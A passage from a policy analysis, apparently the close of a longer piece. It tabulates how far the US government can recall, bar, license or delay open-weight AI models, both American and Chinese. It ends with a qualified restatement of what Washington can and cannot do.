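|---|---|---|---|
| Published models: recall | Technical, after avoidable decisions to publish | Very strong | Nothing in sight |
| Published models: use by American government and business | None for government. For business, mainly cost and political will | Strong for government, moderate for business | Cheap American open models, or a serious attack through a Chinese one |
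| Future American releases | Political, with an untested legal question | Strong against a general ban soon, weak against holding back a single model | An accident, a licensing statute, or a ruling on whether weights are speech |
| Future Chinese releases: stopping them | Political, and the decision is Beijing's | Moderate | Beijing refusing an export licence |
| Future Chinese releases: delaying them | Probably none | Early and thin | DeepSeek matching the frontier on Huawei chips |
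| Hosting companies | Political, because Congress hasn't imposed duties | Strong that a rule could bind American hosts, weak on how much misuse it would prevent | Data on how many misusers would run models elsewhere |

"Washington cannot restrict open-weight models" is true without qualification only in the sense that nobody can recall them. A version that the evidence supports would read:

The United States cannot recall open-weight models that are already public or keep them from a careful criminal. It can bar these models from government systems and require American hosting companies to supervise their use. It could probably require American developers to get a licence before publishing a model with dangerous new abilities, though no court has ruled on such a law and neither Congress nor the president currently seems willing to enact one. It can probably delay Chinese releases by some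 months, but only China can stop them.
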